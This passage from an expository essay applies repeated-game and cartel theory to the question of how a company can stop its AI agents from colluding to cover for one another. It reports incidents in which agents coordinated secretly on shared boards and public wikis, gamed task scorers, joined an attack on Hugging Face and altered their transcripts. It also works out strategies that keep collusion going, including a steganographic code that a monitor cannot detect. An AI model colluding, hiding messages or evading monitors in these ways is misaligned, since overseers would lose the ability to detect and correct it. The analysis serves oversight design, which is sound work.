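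Suppose that at any time the two reviewers either both cover or both report honestly. By the formula, the share of honest periods must then be at least 0.25(1 − δ)/δ divided by the detectability. With δ at 0.95, this minimum is 0.6% without flips and 8% when the company flips a third of the scores. It reaches 100% at a flip rate of about 45%, compared with 48% under Pai and colleagues' limit. The difference grows as the reviewers become more patient. At δ = 0.99, Pai and colleagues' limit rules out steady covering only if a refusal changes the chance of a low score by less than half a percentage point, while Sugaya and Wolitzky's limit rules out this kind of scheme even when the change is as large as 2.5 points.

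The honest share is only 8%, even though symmetric punishment is worthless to the agents at the same flip rate, because the limit covers far more schemes. It applies to every equilibrium, whether the agents see the same signals or different ones. It even applies when a neutral coordinator collects all the signals and privately tells each agent what to do. Such a coordinator could help patient agents by holding scores back and releasing them in batches. The company therefore doesn't have to guess how its agents share what they know, but it does have to count every signal that reaches any of them.

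Sugaya and Wolitzky also prove a partial converse. If every player has its own public signal and detectability is much larger than 1 − δ, a folk theorem holds. They calculate the gap between the necessary and sufficient conditions for a two-player prisoner's dilemma with very frequent moves. To average 0.9 out of a cooperative payoff of 1, the players need detectability of at least 2(1 − δ), but the construction in the proof works only when detectability is at least about 339(1 − δ). Between these values, the theory does not establish whether the players can reach that average.

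### Bits per agent

In a larger team, the same signal has to keep more agents in line. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026), in *Repeated Games with Many Players*, study how this changes with group size. In their model, each agent's action produces an individual outcome, with noise that is independent across agents. For the reviewers, the outcome could be whether an automatic checker flags an agent's review. What the agents see afterwards depends only on these outcomes.

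Channel capacity, *C*, is the most that the signal can reduce uncertainty about the outcomes, on average. A score that is either high or low carries at most one bit of information, however many agents contribute to it. Because the noise is independent, what the signal reveals about one agent reveals nothing about another, so *N* agents have to share the *C* bits. An agent whose share is tiny can hardly influence the signal.

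Cooperation therefore fails when (1 − δ)*N*/*C* is large. The agents then behave, on average, almost as if they had no future together. To cooperate, a team that sees only a single two-valued score needs patience, measured as 1/(1 − δ), that grows at least in proportion to its size. If each agent has its own published score, as sellers on eBay do, *C* grows with the team and this obstacle disappears.

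This result applies to large groups and reveals little about a team of ten. With ten agents, one bit per period and δ at 0.95, (1 − δ)*N*/*C* is about 0.7, which is neither large nor small. Suppose the checker flags 20% of the reviews of agents that cover and 80% of the reviews of agents that refuse. By the theorem's explicit constants, the average temptation that the scheme can overcome is then at most about 8.5 × √(19*C*/*N*), with *C* in natural units (one bit is 0.69). For this bound to fall below 0.5, a team that sees one bit per period would need about 3,800 members, or a team of ten would have to see less than 0.003 bits per period.

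Without noise in individual outcomes, a single bit can discipline a group of any size, as long as it shows whether anyone refused. An accurate alarm that goes off whenever at least one reviewer reports honestly would be ideal for colluding reviewers. But if each agent refuses by accident 5% of the time, the alarm goes off in 40% of periods with ten agents and in 99% with a hundred, so it soon becomes useless as the group grows.

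The noise also has to be independent across agents. If subgroups of *K* agents share the same noise, the limit holds with *KC* in place of *C*, and if the whole group shares it, group size no longer matters. This is a concern for AI teams because copies of one language model may well make the same mistakes on the same inputs. A company that relies on large numbers of agents to weaken the group's monitoring of its own members would do better with agents that make different mistakes.

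A scheme also needs less information if few of its members are tempted to break it. Sugaya and Wolitzky give the example of one seller who can cheat on quality and many buyers who only decide whether to buy. One signal about the seller is enough, however many buyers there are. A team of ten AI agents might resemble this if only one of them could gain from breaking the scheme.

### Publishing a few audits

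When agents can get only a limited number of bits of information, they do best to learn a lot about a few agents at a time. Under random auditing, each agent's outcome becomes public with some fixed probability every period, and nobody learns anything about the rest. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove a folk theorem for random auditing, provided that (1 − δ)*N* log *N*/*C* is small enough. Cooperation fails when the same expression without the factor log *N* is large, so no other signal with the same capacity could do much better in a large group.

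The factor comes from how the proof handles bad luck. The agents divide time into long blocks, and each agent accumulates rewards or penalties during a block based on its own published outcomes. At the end of the block, the agents adjust its future payoff to match the total. Occasionally an agent's total is so extreme that no feasible future payoff can match it, and the block breaks down for everyone. With more agents, this is more likely to happen to at least one of them, so keeping the risk small requires somewhat longer blocks and more patience.

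If the company publishes the results for a fixed share of the agents each period, the patience sufficient to sustain a scheme grows only with log *N*. Publishing spot-check results would therefore give a hidden scheme nearly the best internal monitoring that its information allows. The company can avoid this by keeping the results from the agents.

Limited information also constrains the company. In an earlier version of this work, *Moral Hazard and Repeated Games with Many Agents*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) consider a manager who can extract at most *C* bits about its subordinates' performance and can offer only bounded rewards. Such a manager can motivate at most on the order of *C* subordinates. So although hiring more agents makes it harder for them to police one another, it also makes it harder for the company to reward honest work.

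### Punishing everyone or punishing one

Published audits name an agent, so the others can punish that agent alone. If they can only punish everyone together, as in Green and Porter's price wars, they need far more patience in a large group. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that this patience, measured by 1/(1 − δ), has to grow roughly exponentially with the group's size, *N*, and that better signals don't help.

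The best collective punishment falls on the whole group when the number of bad outcomes passes a threshold. In a large group, that number is nearly always within a distance of its average that grows with √*N*. If the threshold is near the average, the group is often punished for bad luck, and one more refusal seldom changes the result. If the threshold is far above the average, the group is rarely punished for bad luck, but a refusal almost never changes the result either, so the punishment has to be enormous to deter refusals.

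The numbers are less extreme for small teams. Suppose each reviewer covers for one colleague and is covered for by another, with the payoffs of the running example and the same checker as before. The agents see how many reviews the checker flagged but not whose. The scheme works at the lowest possible δ if they all switch permanently to honest reviewing once the checker flags more than a third of the reviews.

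| Agents | Punish when this many reviews are flagged | Lowest δ | Expected length in periods, 1/(1 − δ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 2 | 0.81 | 5 |
| 10 | 4 | 0.92 | 12 |
| 20 | 7 | 0.973 | 37 |
| 50 | 17 | 0.998 | 450 |
| 100 | 34 | 0.9999 | 12,000 |

A team of a hundred would have to expect about 12,000 periods together, which few deployments offer. Five or ten agents need only an ongoing arrangement. At a δ of 0.95, ten agents could sustain a scheme by threatening to punish everyone, but twenty could not. The exponential result therefore suggests that large schemes would depend on punishing individuals, but it is little reassurance about small ones.

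Large human cartels seem to punish members individually. Sugaya and Wolitzky mention the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel with more than 7,000 members and over 90% of Canadian production. It monitors each member's sales and can search rule-breakers' premises, impound their syrup and fine them. Nothing suggests that members keep to the quotas because they fear a price war.

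### Partners who rotate and cannot recognise one another

Under rotation, agents meet a new partner each period. If they don't know who that partner is, a betrayed agent can't retaliate against the right one. Each agent still sees what its current partner did, so the total amount of information grows with the group, but it is scattered among the agents.

In *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992), Kandori showed that a community can cooperate even if each member knows only its own experience. Cooperation is enforced by contagion, in which an agent that meets a refusal to cooperate starts refusing everyone, and its next partners do the same. Because the breakdown eventually reaches the agent that started it, an agent that values the scheme will not be the first to refuse.

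Contagion can be effective in a small pool. Suppose ten reviewers pair off at random each period without recognising one another. After the first refusal, the number of refusing agents usually rises from two to four in the next period. By the fifth period, the original refuser has only a 14% chance of meeting a partner that still covers. With the payoffs of the running example, starting a breakdown stops being worthwhile once δ reaches about 0.68. Private grudges, which work only if agents recognise one another, would require a δ of about 0.82. Hiding names from the agents would therefore make the scheme easier to sustain if it led them to switch from private grudges to contagion.

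It is difficult to get agents to pass the punishment on. A very patient agent that meets a refusal may prefer to keep covering, because this slows the breakdown and lets it benefit from what remains of the scheme. *Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (Ellison, 1994) addresses this problem. Lecture notes from Northwestern University (2023) set out its argument in three steps. First, all players see a random number after each period, which they use to agree on when to forgive and resume cooperating. The punishment can then last long enough to deter refusals, but not so long that agents would rather slow it down. This allows sufficiently patient players to cooperate whatever the values of *g* and the loss from betrayal. Second, the players can manage without the random number. Third, the scheme survives occasional mistakes.

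The third step matters because contagion seems so fragile that a single mistake could end cooperation across the whole community. Ellison found that players still do nearly as well with small amounts of noise as with none, but this result doesn't extend to substantial noise. If the checker's reports were the reviewers' only evidence about their partners and were wrong 20% of the time, false alarms would start new breakdowns almost constantly.

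### A few agents that always refuse

Ellison also noted that contagion would fail if even one player always defected. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, proved a theorem that extends this point from contagion to every strategy. They call players who always defect "bad types". In the cover-up example, the bad types are reviewers that always report honestly, and a company might add some on purpose.

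Suppose an ordinary agent imitates the honest agents and always refuses. If there are *n* honest agents, the pool now behaves as if there were *n* + 1. Nobody knows the true number, and if *n* and *n* + 1 are about equally likely, the others can hardly react to the difference. The imitator must therefore do about as well as the honest agents do. And an agent that refuses always does better than one that covers in the same anonymous pool, so in equilibrium the ordinary agents almost never cover. However patient the agents are, cooperation disappears for any δ as the pool grows, provided the number of honest agents stays uncertain enough.

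The theorem's upper limit on how often ordinary agents cover is four or five times the probability of the most likely number of honest agents among the others, so the limit is low only when that number is hard to predict. If each agent in a pool of ten has a 10% chance of being honest, that probability is 0.39 and the limit exceeds 100%, which rules out nothing. In a pool of a hundred, the limit is 64%, and it falls to 10% only in a pool of more than 4,000. The theorem therefore gives no guarantee for a small team, although one honest agent is still enough to defeat plain contagion there.

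The argument fails if everyone knows exactly how many honest agents there are, because an imitator then changes a number that the others can check. A company that adds honest reviewers should therefore vary their number and keep it secret. It also has to rotate partners evenly. With the running example's payoffs, the argument requires that no pair is more than about 1.22 times as likely to meet as any other.

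Above all, the agents must stay anonymous. Kandori's second result in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* is a folk theorem for communities whose members carry labels, such as a reputation or a licence, that change systematically with their behaviour. Any stable identifier in the review logs could support such a label.

A later paper, *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2023), examines what a few committed defectors can do when everyone knows who is who. They can still prevent cooperation if defecting guarantees more than the population's average payoff. This is the case when people contribute voluntarily to a public good, because those who contribute nothing still enjoy it. Reviewers who know one another's names, however, can stop covering for the honest ones and keep covering for one another. The honest agents then get 0 while the others get close to 1, so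 imitating the honest agents is no longer attractive.

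## Private signals, and why hiding information can help or hurt a scheme

A company can also stop its agents from seeing the same information. Suppose it replaces the team score with a private notice telling each reviewer whether its own work passed review. The notice is bad with probability 0.2 if the partner covered and 0.8 if the partner refused, and the errors in the two notices are independent. Each agent now has evidence about its partner in particular, which the team score never gave it, but neither knows what the other has seen.

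### Why trigger strategies unravel

Suppose both agents plan to cover until they get a bad notice and then refuse forever. After the first period, A gets a bad notice. If B is following the plan, it covered, so A can infer that the notice is wrong. B doesn't know that A received it, and with probability 0.8 B's own notice was good, so B will go on covering.

A then does better to ignore the bad notice. With δ at 0.9, refusing from now on is worth about 1.46 to A in total, because B will probably soon get a bad notice and stop covering too. Covering once more before refusing is worth about 1.75. But if A ignores bad notices, B can refuse without being punished, and the plan fails. *The Impact of Monitoring in Infinitely Repeated Games* (Aoyagi, Bhaskar and Fréchette, 2015) explains that this reasoning rules out any equilibrium in which players cooperate with certainty and punish after a single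 bad private signal.

A public score avoids the problem because each agent knows that the other has seen the low score and is about to punish. Private notices can come close to this if their errors are strongly correlated, since a bad notice then suggests that the partner got one too.

### Strategies that need no guesswork

In 2002, Jeffrey Ely and Juuso Välimäki avoided the problem with strategies that economists now call belief-free. Each player randomises its response to its signals so that its partner is always indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and therefore doesn't need to guess what the player has seen.

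In the running example, let A cover for certain after a good notice and with probability β after a bad one. Covering costs B 0.5 now. It also raises the chance that A gets a good notice from 0.2 to 0.8, which makes A more likely to cover next period by 0.6 × (1 − β). Being covered for is worth 1.5 to B, discounted by 0.9. B is indifferent when

0.9 × 1.5 × 0.6 × (1 − β) = 0.5,

which gives a β of about 0.38. A responds only to its latest notice, so B's choice today affects nothing beyond the next period, and the equation holds whatever happened before.

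If both agents use this strategy and start by covering, each averages 0.83, which is exactly the limit for symmetric schemes with a public score of the same accuracy. The agents need a little more patience, with a δ of at least 0.56 instead of 0.5. They also tolerate less noise. Since 1 − β cannot exceed 1, a refusal has to raise the chance of a bad notice by at least a third, even if the agents are extremely patient. The company can therefore break the scheme by flipping just over 22% of the notices, whereas it has to flip a third to break the symmetric scheme with a public score.

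Ely and Välimäki proved a folk theorem for the prisoner's dilemma, which includes the cover-up game, when private signals are nearly accurate. Takuo Sugaya later proved that in almost any repeated game where each player's signal can take enough different values, sufficiently patient players can sustain the usual range of outcomes without talking. In his proof, players divide time into long blocks and use some of their actions as messages.

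Schemes are therefore still possible with private signals, but these strategies are hard for the agents to carry out. A has to choose β to fit B's discount factor, B's temptation and the accuracy of the notices. If B's δ is really 0.8, B loses 0.5 by covering and gains only 0.44 in future benefits, so it always refuses. A also has no positive reason to use the right β, because it is indifferent.

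People do not seem to cooperate in this way. The formula implies that agents should react more strongly to noisier notices, with 1 − β rising from 0.46 when 10% of the notices are wrong to 0.62 when 20% are. But according to Aoyagi and colleagues, subjects in an experiment by Hitoshi Matsushima and Tomohisa Toyama responded more strongly when the signals were more accurate.

### What agents gain by comparing notes

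A simpler solution is for players to publicly announce what they have privately seen, an approach that Olivier Compte and, separately, Michihiro Kandori and Hitoshi Matsushima analysed in 1998. Everyone hears the announcements and so knows when to punish.

Players may have reason to make dishonest announcements. A might accuse B falsely if it gains when the group punishes B, or hide a bad notice if the punishment also hurts A. Making each player's future payoff independent of its own reports removes these incentives, and this is easier with three or more players. For instance, if A reports that B refused, B can owe extra favours to C, so A gains nothing by lying. Compte's players also delay their reports for several periods, which makes punishment less wasteful for the same reason that releasing scores in batches does.

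Yu Awaya and Vijay Krishna showed in 2016 that even two firms can benefit from exchanging reports that nobody can verify. Each firm sets its price secretly and sees only its own sales, which are too noisy to reveal much about the other firm's price. But while both charge the agreed price, their sales tend to rise and fall together, and a secret price cut weakens this correlation. The firms therefore tell each other their sales and start a price war if the figures are too far apart. A firm that has cut its price can't reliably report a matching figure, because it can no longer estimate the other firm's sales well from its own. When sales are noisy but strongly correlated, the firms can earn more this way than in any equilibrium without communication.

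The two reviewers could do the same. Suppose each reviewer's notice is bad with probability 0.4 after its partner covers and 0.6 after its partner refuses. A symmetric scheme based on a public score was worthless at this ratio of 1.5. Suppose also that the two notices always match when both agents cover, perhaps because the same faulty test affects both, but are independent when one refuses. Bao, Dvorak and Fehrler (2025) designed a laboratory experiment with this kind of correlation, although their subjects see both signals.

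The reviewers report their notices at the same time and stop covering for good if the reports differ. As long as both cover, the reports always match, so the reviewers never have to punish each other. If B refuses to cover, A's notice is bad with probability 0.6, so B's best lie is to report a bad notice too. The reports still differ with probability 0.4. To deter B, future payoffs must be worth 0.5/0.4 = 1.25, which requires a δ of about 0.56. The reviewers can then earn the full payoff of 1 in every period.

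Banning such reports removes both the comparison that exposes a refusal and the shared knowledge of when to punish. Strategies that need no communication, such as Ely and Välimäki's, remain possible under a ban, but they fail in this example because the notices are too noisy. *Maintaining Privacy in Cartels* (Sugaya and Wolitzky, 2018) describes communication in this literature as a way to make monitoring more precise, which can be necessary for collusion when the signals are poor enough. The Danish concrete makers had little reason to trust one another's word about discounts, but the firms in Awaya and Krishna's model can use reports without trusting them. Status updates between a company's agents may therefore help them collude even if nobody can check the updates.

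A ban may be hard to enforce if agents can hide messages in ordinary text. The company can still make the reports less useful by controlling their order. If B always writes second, it can copy A's report and refuse without risk. The company can also add errors to the notices. If it flips each agent's notice independently 10% of the time, the reports of two loyal agents differ in 18% of periods, and the most they can earn by punishing mismatches falls from 1 to 0.63. At a flip rate of just under 18%, comparing reports becomes worthless.

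### Cartels that hid information from their own members

Some cartels have chosen to limit what their members learn about each other, which suggests that less information doesn't always weaken a scheme. At Italian meetings of a cartel in isostatic graphite, an industrial material, members passed round a calculator and each secretly added its own sales. Each member could use the total to work out its own market share, but not anyone else's. A European cartel in copper plumbing tubes began with a spreadsheet of each firm's deliveries and later switched to a statistical bureau that returned only totals. Both cartels were already clearly breaking the law, so a wish to comply with it doesn't explain why they hid individual firms' figures.

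Sugaya and Wolitzky distinguish three effects of giving cartel members more information. It helps them detect cheating and set the most profitable prices, but it also shows each member when and where cheating would pay most.

The running example can also show the third effect. Suppose each agent sees everything its partner did, and the temptation to refuse is 0.2 in half of all periods and 0.8 in the other half, when the company pays a bonus for finding faults. If the agents learn about the bonus only afterwards, they weigh the average temptation of 0.5, and covering is sustainable if δ is at least one third, as before. If they know in advance, they have to resist a temptation of 0.8 to keep covering in the bonus periods, which requires a δ of at least 0.44. At a δ of 0.4, announcing the bonus in advance would therefore end covering in those periods and halve the scheme's value.

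This is consistent with Kandori's result that scrambling a public signal cannot help a scheme, because that result applies when players already know the current payoffs and act only on public information. Agents can agree to ignore a particular fact when deciding whether to punish, but they can't stop a partner from using it to choose when to defect.

Sugaya and Wolitzky's main theorem concerns cartels whose firms agree to stay out of one another's home markets. Each firm can serve its home market more cheaply than the others can. The theorem has three main conditions. A firm always notices when another enters its home market. It needs to know only its own costs and local demand to set the best price there. It can also observe the other firms' costs, which lets the firms punish an intruder as harshly as possible.

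More precise information about rivals' prices and sales then never lowers the patience the cartel needs, and usually raises it. Firms can catch an intruder and set prices at home without this information, but it helps an intruder work out where demand is strong and how high the local firm's price is likely to be. An intruder that knows each firm's sales can pick the right price in every market, while one that knows only total sales has to guess and will undercut too far in some markets and too little in others.

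The copper tube cartel fits these conditions quite well. Each country had its own certification label for the tubes until at least 1995, which made foreign tubes easy to spot. The wider evidence is thin. Three of the four cartels that relied heavily on pooled figures also divided up markets in this way, compared with ten of the other 20 in the same survey. Sugaya and Wolitzky stress that none of the correlations they found is statistically significant. Cartels may also pool figures because firms are more willing to hand them over if only totals come back, though this wouldn't explain pooling in cartels whose auditors could inspect the members' books.

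The first condition matters most, because it lets the cartel's members perfectly monitor the one thing they have promised to do. Sugaya and Wolitzky relax it in an example with two firms, where more precise information helps each firm both detect intruders and learn about demand in the other's market. The cartel then needs the same patience with no information as with perfect information, and less patience at any level of precision in between. In a case like this, a principal that moves from full transparency to partial secrecy would make the scheme easier to sustain.

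Privacy can help firms collude even when demand and costs never change. In another example, one firm has to charge a low price in some periods to keep its rival out, and will do so only if it can charge a high price in the next period. If the rival saw the low price, it would know a high one was coming and enter. A mediator prevents this by telling the first firm when to switch without telling the rival. Sugaya and Wolitzky prove this only for discount factors between 0.148 and 0.149, so the example shows that the effect is possible, but not that it is common.

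### The ring that kept its winning bid secret

*The Value of Privacy in Cartels* (Kawai, Nakabayashi and Ortner, 2024) uses court records to reconstruct how a group of building contractors in Kumatori, Japan, dealt with an unusually tempting project. The contractors rigged the town's auctions by taking turns to win. Normally the designated winner underbid the others by only about 0.9% of the reserve price, which was the most the town would pay. In August 2006, the town invited five of them to bid for a public housing project with a reserve price of 657 million yen, about 17 times the usual size.

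To keep the other four bidders from estimating the costs, the ring collected their project plans right after the town's briefing and returned them only the day before the auction. On auction day, an organiser showed each of the four a slip of paper with the amount to bid, always above 700 million yen. None of them knew that the designated winner would bid 630 million.

A defector that knows the winning bid can undercut it slightly and be sure to win, but one that doesn't know it has to choose between a low bid that earns little and a higher bid that may lose. The town published all the bids after each auction, so the ring would discover even a failed attempt and could punish it.

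Kawai and colleagues model this by letting the winner draw its bid at random. By their estimates, the member that would have to wait longest for its next turn stood to lose roughly 83 million yen in future profits if it undercut the winner. Winning the housing project at close to the reserve price would have earned it about 164 million. The winner can therefore keep its bid high as long as a member bidding close to the reserve price would undercut it no more than about half the time. Its bid then lies between about 575 and 656 million yen, a range that includes the actual bid of 630 million. If the others had known the bid, the ring would have had to lower it to about 545 million to keep them from undercutting it.

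Kawai and colleagues estimate that random bids raise the ring's profits by about 56% over its whole stream of projects. This assumes a 25% profit margin and depends on how often very large projects come up, but their data contain only one such project. The court records are firmer evidence of the motive. According to the ruling, the organisers set the losing bids above 700 million yen specifically so that the others would struggle to guess the winning bid.

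In the model, the town can also make random bids useless to the ring by publishing only the winning bid and the winner's name, because a member that tries to undercut the winner and fails then goes unnoticed. The town can still keep the losing bids for investigators, who can check whether the winning bid was far below the others, a sign of collusion. For the housing project, the gap was 11.4% of the reserve price.

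### An intermediary that chooses what to reveal

The Kumatori organisers controlled what the other bidders knew. In *Collusion with Optimal Information Disclosure*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) work out how an intermediary should do this to maximise a cartel's profit. The intermediary might be a pricing service that knows current demand when its client firms do not.

In a simple example, two firms sell the same product, which costs nothing to make. Customers buy *s* minus the price, where *s* is 2 or 4 with equal probability, and the discount factor δ is 0.5. If the firms know *s* when they set their prices, they can charge the monopoly price of 1 when demand is low. When demand is high, each firm would be too tempted to undercut the other and take the whole monopoly profit of 4, so they have to cut the price to about 0.27, which gives a joint profit of 1. If the intermediary reveals nothing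 about *s*, they can charge 1.5 in every period, and their average joint profit rises from 1 to 2.25.

Knowing the level of demand also helps firms set the right price, so concealing everything is seldom best. When the firms sell identical products, the most profitable policy is to reveal the exact level of demand when it is low, and only that it exceeds some cutoff when it is high. More patient firms can resist more temptation, so the intermediary can tell them more. Prices are higher at every level of demand than under full disclosure. If the products differ, revealing the very highest levels as well may be more profitable. All firms get the same message in this analysis, although private messages could help a cartel even more.

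Sugaya and Wolitzky compare their model with RealPage, a company whose software recommends rents to landlords using confidential data from many of them. RealPage doesn't show its clients the data on specific competitors, and says this is because of the risk of an antitrust case. Sugaya and Wolitzky have no direct evidence that it withholds the data to discourage clients from undercutting one another, but they find that the available evidence on rents fits their prediction of flexible prices in downturns and steadier prices in good times.

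In a team of AI agents, an orchestrating agent that assigns the work and sees more than the others could play the same role. If it took part in a scheme, it could keep the others from knowing when they would gain the most by breaking the scheme. The company can prevent this by giving every agent that information directly.

### What to hide and what to reveal

Hiding information breaks a scheme when the agents would have used it to learn what their partners did or to agree on when to punish. It protects a scheme when the agents would notice a defection anyway and would mainly have used the information to see when defecting is worthwhile. A company that does not know which case it faces can choose what to reveal based on when the agents would learn it. Before the agents act, it should tell them what they could gain by being honest and, if it can, what their partners are about to do. Afterwards,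 it should tell them as little as possible about what their partners did.

For the two reviewers, this means announcing in advance the bonuses for honest reports and not showing the agents the results of individual reviews. In Kumatori, it would have meant making sure every bidder kept its copy of the plans and publishing only the winning bid.

The same information can help a firm detect a rival's past defection and decide whether to defect itself. A rival's past sales, for example, may show both whether it kept to the agreement and where demand is strong today. Delay can separate these uses only if the information goes out of date faster as a guide to whether defecting is tempting now than as evidence of past defection. In that case delay favours the scheme, because it weakens the temptation to defect more than it weakens detection.

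Revealing temptations works best against schemes that are already close to failing, either because the agents are impatient or because their monitoring is poor. If both reviewers see everything and δ is 0.9, the future of the scheme is worth 9 to each of them, so announcing a bonus that raises the temptation from 0.5 to 0.8 would change nothing.

### People under three kinds of monitoring

The theory predicts that private signals make cooperation much harder to organise. Aoyagi and colleagues tested this in the laboratory by changing only what the players saw. Pairs of subjects played a repeated prisoner's dilemma that continued after each round with probability 0.9. Under perfect monitoring, each player saw the other's choice. In the other two conditions, each choice produced a signal that was wrong 10% of the time. Under public monitoring, both players saw both signals, and under private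 monitoring, each player saw only the signal of their partner's choice. The expected payoffs were the same in all three conditions.

Subjects cooperated about as often under private monitoring as under the other two kinds. They matched their partner's choice slightly less often, but still far more often than if they had chosen independently.

Subjects cooperated differently depending on the monitoring. Under perfect monitoring, the most common cooperative strategies all punished a single defection. Under both kinds of noisy monitoring, the most common ones all tolerated at least one bad signal before punishing. Subjects with private signals were slower to resume cooperation after a punishment than those with public signals. In the version of the study published in 2019, Aoyagi and colleagues conclude that these changes reduce the harm noise does to cooperation.

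This is discouraging for a company that hopes to stop a scheme just by making signals private. The subjects couldn't talk to each other, and in theory they needed intricate randomised strategies, yet they did about as well as pairs who saw everything. But their signals were fairly accurate, and each was about one partner, so the experiment provides little evidence about much noisier signals or a pooled score.

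An earlier experiment, *Collusion as Public Monitoring Becomes Noisy* (Aoyagi and Fréchette, 2008), varied the noise in a public signal and found that subjects earned less as the noise increased. They earned less than the theoretical maximum when there was little noise, but more than it when there was a lot. People may therefore keep cooperating at noise levels where a scheme would be worthless according to a calculation like the one for flipped scores.

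Better information also does not guarantee more cooperation. In an experiment by Camera and Casari, anonymous members of a group could pay to learn about their counterparts' past conduct or to create a public record of it. They used both options often, but cooperated no more than groups without them. Aoyagi and colleagues review other experiments in which cooperation was fragile when subjects changed partners every round, and only very small groups sustained it. In these experiments, frequent partner changes hindered cooperation more than private signals did within a fixed pair.

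### Language models that see only their own clients

Private information takes a different form when a few language models each advise many clients. *Who Is Really Playing?* (Shaki, Hartman and colleagues, 2026) treats this as a repeated game between the models. Clients meet at random and follow the advice they get, and each model tries to maximise its own clients' total payoff. A model can observe what happened in its own clients' interactions but not which model advised the other side.

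Shaki and colleagues prove a folk theorem showing that patient models can hold one another to an agreement despite this. The equilibrium is only approximate, so a model might gain a little by deviating.

Each model has so many randomly matched clients that it can work out from their interactions how often clients across the population chose each action. In effect, all the models see the same accurate public signal, but they can't see which model caused a change in it. Suppose three models each advise 80% of the clients in a different role and 10% in each of the other two. If 1% of the clients in some role choose the wrong action, any of the three models could be responsible.

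The proof solves this by putting one model at a time under review. At secret random moments, the model under review gives its clients unusual advice, which visibly changes their behaviour. If another model deviates often enough to gain much, some of its deviations will coincide with these tests. The change is then larger than the model under review could have caused alone, so the others clear that model and review the next one. When the deviator is under review, no other model is deviating, so it isn't cleared. If unexpected changes occur more often than its tests would cause, the others punish it for a fixed number of periods and then resume the agreement.

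This procedure requires the models to know one another's market shares, follow the same review schedule and keep playing the same game. Shaki and colleagues present it as a possibility for future systems and do not claim that current models behave this way. The procedure shows that restricting each model to its own clients' data is a weak safeguard when it has many clients who mix at random, because their data is then a good sample of what everyone does. A model with a few dozen clients, or with clients who deal only with one another, would learn much less about the rest of the market.

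## Side channels, hidden codes and what an overseer can detect

Limiting what each agent sees works only if the agents can't tell each other the rest, and even one bit per period can be enough to defeat it. When the two reviewers told each other only whether their private notices were good or bad, they could cover for each other all the time. If the company bans such reports, its agents may find a channel it overlooked or hide the reports in messages it allows.

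### Message boards that nobody planned

METR investigated roughly 1,200 agents that were each supposed to work alone. In five days, they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files through infrastructure they shared for another purpose. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, mainly because they hoped to learn how their tasks were scored.

All of this was stored on OpenAI's own systems, in terse but readable English. Yet according to Willison (2026), in *OpenAI's rogue agents were caught communicating via public wikis*, OpenAI discovered the attack only on 19 July, eleven days after the first message on the main board. OpenAI could later give METR a nearly complete copy of the messages, along with about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. There was so much material that METR's investigators had to leave most of the reading to other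 AI agents, which were often unreliable.

The agents believed that an automated scorer would read their transcripts and disqualify any agent that had obtained an answer improperly. OpenAI had never switched on such a check, and the agents cheated despite believing in it. At least a fifth of them showed a clear interest in tampering with their transcripts. METR found altered records in about 7% of the transcripts, though all of the alterations were small tests. An overseer that relies on records its agents can alter may therefore lose those records without deterring cheating.

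Threats of punishment did little to hold this group together. Many of the agents had been given impossible tasks by mistake, so they all wanted a general way to fool the scorer. Some ran experiments that gathered information for the others but risked failing their own task. "Recruiters" looked for agents with little budget left and pressed them to take part in these experiments. METR also describes the agents as generally inclined to help peers. Agents like these have little temptation to defect, so making it harder for them to check on one another would probably have achieved little, and OpenAI would have had to close the channel or read it instead.

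A second case became public on 4 September 2026, when Sydney Von Arx, Cormac Slade Byrd, Spencer Kitts and Thomas Larsen published *Discovery of a new OpenAI agent message board*. Agents had been leaving one another answers to timed tasks on a dormant German wiki for software developers. They used 3,700 self-chosen names and posted about 18,000 messages over six weeks, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI agents discussed ways to escape their sandbox on public wiki* (2026). One agent can use several names, so the number of agents is uncertain.

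Anyone on the internet could read these posts. A moderator noticed them on 2 June and deleted them as spam, but two weeks later the agents made about 13,000 edits in one week. When the agents noticed the deletions, they began making backup copies. Activity stopped on 22 June, presumably because OpenAI ended the runs, as Willison suggests. It returned briefly in July.

The moderator saw the posts but did not know what they were for. The researchers who later worked out their purpose could see only the posts, not the agents' instructions, their reasoning or who ran them. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s AI agents secretly used a German wiki website* that OpenAI stayed quiet about the incident for weeks. Volunteers soon found more such sites, according to Axios' *Researchers playing rogue AI agent hide-and-seek on the open web* (2026). The posts were public for weeks, but nobody outside OpenAI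 who saw them had both a reason to be suspicious and the means to investigate.

Restricting communication still helps because it changes what the company has to look for. If agents are never supposed to communicate, any message between them is evidence of a problem, whatever its content. The company has to distinguish harmless messages from covert coordination only if agents are allowed to discuss their work.

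But an overseer can't rely on the limits on how much information a scheme needs if a restriction might leak. Sugaya and Wolitzky's bound rules out steady covering by a team of ten only if the team sees less than 0.003 bits per period. One hidden yes-or-no report per period can carry one bit, which is more than 300 times as much.

### Codes that no reader can find

Steganography is the practice of hiding a message inside another that looks innocent. It is perfectly secure if messages with hidden content have exactly the same probability distribution as messages without it.

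Suppose honest reviewers end each report with "No concerns" or "Looks fine", choosing at random with equal probability. Agents A and B share a secret list of coin tosses, one per period, and A uses this table to choose its closing words.

| A's private notice | Secret toss is heads | Secret toss is tails |
|---|---|---|
| Good | "No concerns" | "Looks fine" |
| Bad | "Looks fine" | "No concerns" |

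B looks up the toss and works out what A's notice was. The company doesn't know the toss, so it sees "No concerns" with probability 0.5 whether A's notice was good or bad, and whether or not A is using a code. The likelihood ratio is 1 for every report, and it is still 1 after a thousand reports because each period has a new toss. A monitor that reads only the messages can do no better than guess, however capable it is.

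The company has a better chance against a code that imitates honest messages less well. Denamganaï (2026), in *Detecting Covert Collusion between AI Agents through Partner-Outsider Positive Listening*, gives a limit that depends on ε, the relative entropy between innocent and coded messages, which measures how far their probabilities differ. Suppose a monitor scores one message of each kind for suspicion. The chance that it gives the coded one the higher score, counting ties as half, is at most

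0.5 + √(ε/2).

This chance is known as the AUROC. A monitor that guesses gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

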